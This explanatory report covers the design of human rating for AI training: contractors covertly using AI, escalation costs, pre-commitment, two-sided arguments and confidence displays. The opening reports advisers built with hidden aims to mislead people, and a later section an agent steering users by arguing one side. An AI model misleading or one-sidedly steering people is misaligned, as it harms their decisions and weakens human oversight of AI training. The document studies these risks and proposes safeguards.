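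The hidden aim raised the odds of preferring the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants called the first kind of misleading adviser helpful and 78.9% called the second kind helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. These advisers were meant to mislead people, unlike an ordinary rating assistant, but the result shows that a project can't judge an assistant by asking raters whether it helped.

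### Hidden help on OpenAI projects

Some raters use AI without telling anyone, like the OpenAI contractors mentioned earlier who lost their jobs for it. Cox (2026) reported these cases in September in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, based on interviews with three contractors and internal documents, one of which indicates that projects can include more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using it after needing "a little boost".

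Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The contractors' accounts show that covert use happens, but not how common it is, because they come from a few anonymous people and nobody has published a rate.

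The companies' checks probably miss many cases of AI use. The contractors who review others' work are not allowed to use AI detection tools, which the instructions call unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. A rater who only picks the better of two outputs leaves no wording to examine, and can wait a few minutes before clicking to avoid seeming too fast.

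Projects can't reliably measure raters' competence when raters secretly use AI. Suppose a rater would be right on 55% of cardiology comparisons alone, but secretly consults an AI that is right on 90%. The rater copies the AI's verdicts and reports 90% confidence. On gold items, this rater appears highly accurate and perfectly calibrated. The project concludes that the rater understands cardiology and sends them more cardiology comparisons, including ones that other raters have escalated.

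The AI may do worst on those escalated comparisons. If a router sends people the items that its own AI rater is unsure about, a rater who consults a similar model will return much the same uncertain verdict, now labelled as a human's. The 90% accuracy on gold items won't apply to these comparisons. Raters who copy the same AI also can't correct one another's errors. A majority of three raters who are each right 90% of the time would be right 97% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 90% of the time if all three copied the same AI.

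A bonus meant to encourage honest skipping can instead encourage raters to use AI covertly. Under Double or Nothing with a 75% threshold, a rater who is right 55% of the time does best to skip. If the rater can secretly consult an AI that is right 90% of the time, each answer multiplies the expected bonus by 1.2, so the rater does better to answer with the AI's help than to skip.

A project could respond by building an approved assistant into the rating form and recording what it showed the rater. Raters could still use other tools, but they would have less reason to. A paid option to escalate would reduce that reason further, since a struggling rater could pass the item on.

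Raters can also undermine these measurements without secretly using AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

### Recording a verdict before showing help

If raters record an answer before seeing any AI assistance, project staff can see what they think unaided and how the assistance changes it. The form for this first answer should include a "cannot judge" option, since a forced guess would be of little use and the rater might then feel obliged to defend it.

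The record matters because raters who are equally accurate with AI help can differ greatly in value. Suppose an AI gives verdicts on 100 gold items and gets 80 right. One rater accepts all 100 verdicts. Another checks them and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, but also 12 of the 80 right ones.

| | Accepts everything | Checks the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts with help | 80 | 80 |
| Disagreements with the AI | 0 | 24 |
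| AI errors among the disagreements | 0 | 12 |
| Expected cost if the project escalates every disagreement | 200 | 140 |

The costs are the same as in the escalation example, but leave out the raters' pay. The second rater's disagreements let the project find more than half of the AI's errors by sending 24 comparisons to an expert. The first rater adds nothing to the AI's verdicts. A project that recorded only the final verdicts would pay both raters the same and think them equally good.

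Committing to a side before seeing the AI's may also make raters more independent, but the evidence is weak. On 77% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent revealed its side before the participant had taken one. When participants had taken a side first, they still switched more often than not if the agent disagreed. The agent's lean had a smaller effect in those cases (53 points rather than 72), but participants chose whether to take a side first, so those who did may simply have had stronger views.

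Koch recommends asking people for a prediction before they see an AI's reasoning, and cites in support a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than a control group while using it, but 17% worse in later tests without it. A version that made students set out their own reasoning before it revealed answers largely avoided this later loss. This is evidence about keeping a skill rather than resisting a bad suggestion, and raters need to do both if a project relies on them to catch an AI's mistakes.

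### Presenting the best case for both sides

Most of the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial came from arguing for only one option. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, but the trial didn't test either idea.

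Recchia and colleagues did test arguments for both answers. These improved people's accuracy when the AI's own answer was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. The two findings are compatible because an assistant is usually right. Suppose the AI is right with probability q. If reading both arguments raises a rater's accuracy by g on items the AI gets wrong, and lowers it by h on items the AI gets right, overall accuracy changes by

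(1 − q)g − qh

The change is positive only when g/h is greater than q/(1 − q). If the AI is right 75% of the time, the gain on its errors has to be more than three times the loss on its correct answers, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times. As the AI gets more accurate, raters' doubts about its correct answers more easily outweigh the errors they catch.

A project can improve these odds by using opposing arguments only where the AI is likely to be wrong. If the AI is right on 60% of a group of items, the arguments break even when the accuracy gain on the items it gets wrong is 1.5 times the loss on the items it gets right. In a fact-checking experiment, Google DeepMind used opposing arguments on items its AI was unsure about and found no significant benefit, possibly because raters had too much to read. Shorter arguments that point to evidence a rater can check might work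 better.

The method also requires the true argument to be more convincing than the false one. A history teacher who reads two fluent arguments about heart medication may end up unsure, which is useful if it leads them to escalate. If they instead choose the better-written one, the second argument only gives them another chance to be misled.

### Showing confidence that separates right from wrong

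Raters' confidence tends to follow the AI's, so the AI's confidence needs to be informative. As with raters, calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose two assistants are each right on 80 out of 100 comparisons, and a rater copies each assistant's verdicts and confidence. The project escalates any comparison where the rater's confidence is below 75%.

| | Assistant with uniform confidence | Assistant with varied confidence |
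|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 100 | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 |
| Right verdicts | 80 of 100 | 57 of 60, and 23 of 40 |
| Comparisons escalated | 0 | 40 |
| Errors kept | 20 | 3 |
| Expected cost | 200 | 130 |

Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the rater decide what to escalate. Even then, the project could have used the AI's confidence to escalate the same 40 comparisons without the rater. Showing raters the AI's confidence is useful only if they combine it with their own knowledge.

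People don't reliably make good use of an AI's confidence. The radiologists often overrode the AI when its confidence was high, the participants who received feedback in Ma and colleagues' study leaned towards whichever answer was given with more confidence, and some of the DeepMind raters did worse when they saw the AI's full output and confidence.

It may be better to show the AI's confidence to the router and only the evidence to the rater. For raters who do need an explanation, Koch cites research by von Zahn and colleagues, who found that explanations that show how the AI's reasoning differs from a person's own can help that person judge their abilities and delegate better. An explanation that identifies the disputed step, such as the dose limit for patients with kidney disease, prompts the rater to ask whether they know that limit or are taking the AI's word for it.

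### Asking whether the rater could have judged unaided

People who have used an AI assistant are poor judges of its influence on them, so simply asking raters is an unreliable way to learn whether the competence is theirs or the tool's. In the Anthropic trial, most participants repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. Turner concludes that self-reports of reliance on AI give an incomplete picture of its influence. A rater who has just read a clear explanation may sincerely believe they would have worked it out themselves.

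It makes more sense to ask raters whether they expect to be able to judge an item alone before they see any AI help than afterwards. Once they have seen the help, the form could ask what they checked for themselves, such as a quotation, a calculation or a line of code. A supervisor can verify an answer like "I compared the dose with the guideline", whereas "I agreed with the explanation" suggests that the verdict is mostly the AI's.

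The project also needs to test these answers by withholding the assistant's help on a random sample of items. Suppose a rater is right on 85% of gold items with the assistant and 55% without it. If the assistant only gives verdicts, the project should treat the rater's verdicts as copies of the assistant's and send difficult cardiology comparisons to someone else. If the assistant supplies passages that the rater checks, the 30-point difference may mean that the rater's judgement has really improved.

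Staff can distinguish these two possibilities by occasionally planting an error in the help, for example by giving the rater a passage that supports one answer and a summary that wrongly favours the other. A rater who reads the passage will notice the conflict, while one who relies on the summary will repeat its mistake. Raters should know beforehand that these tests happen, and staff should keep the affected verdicts out of the training data.
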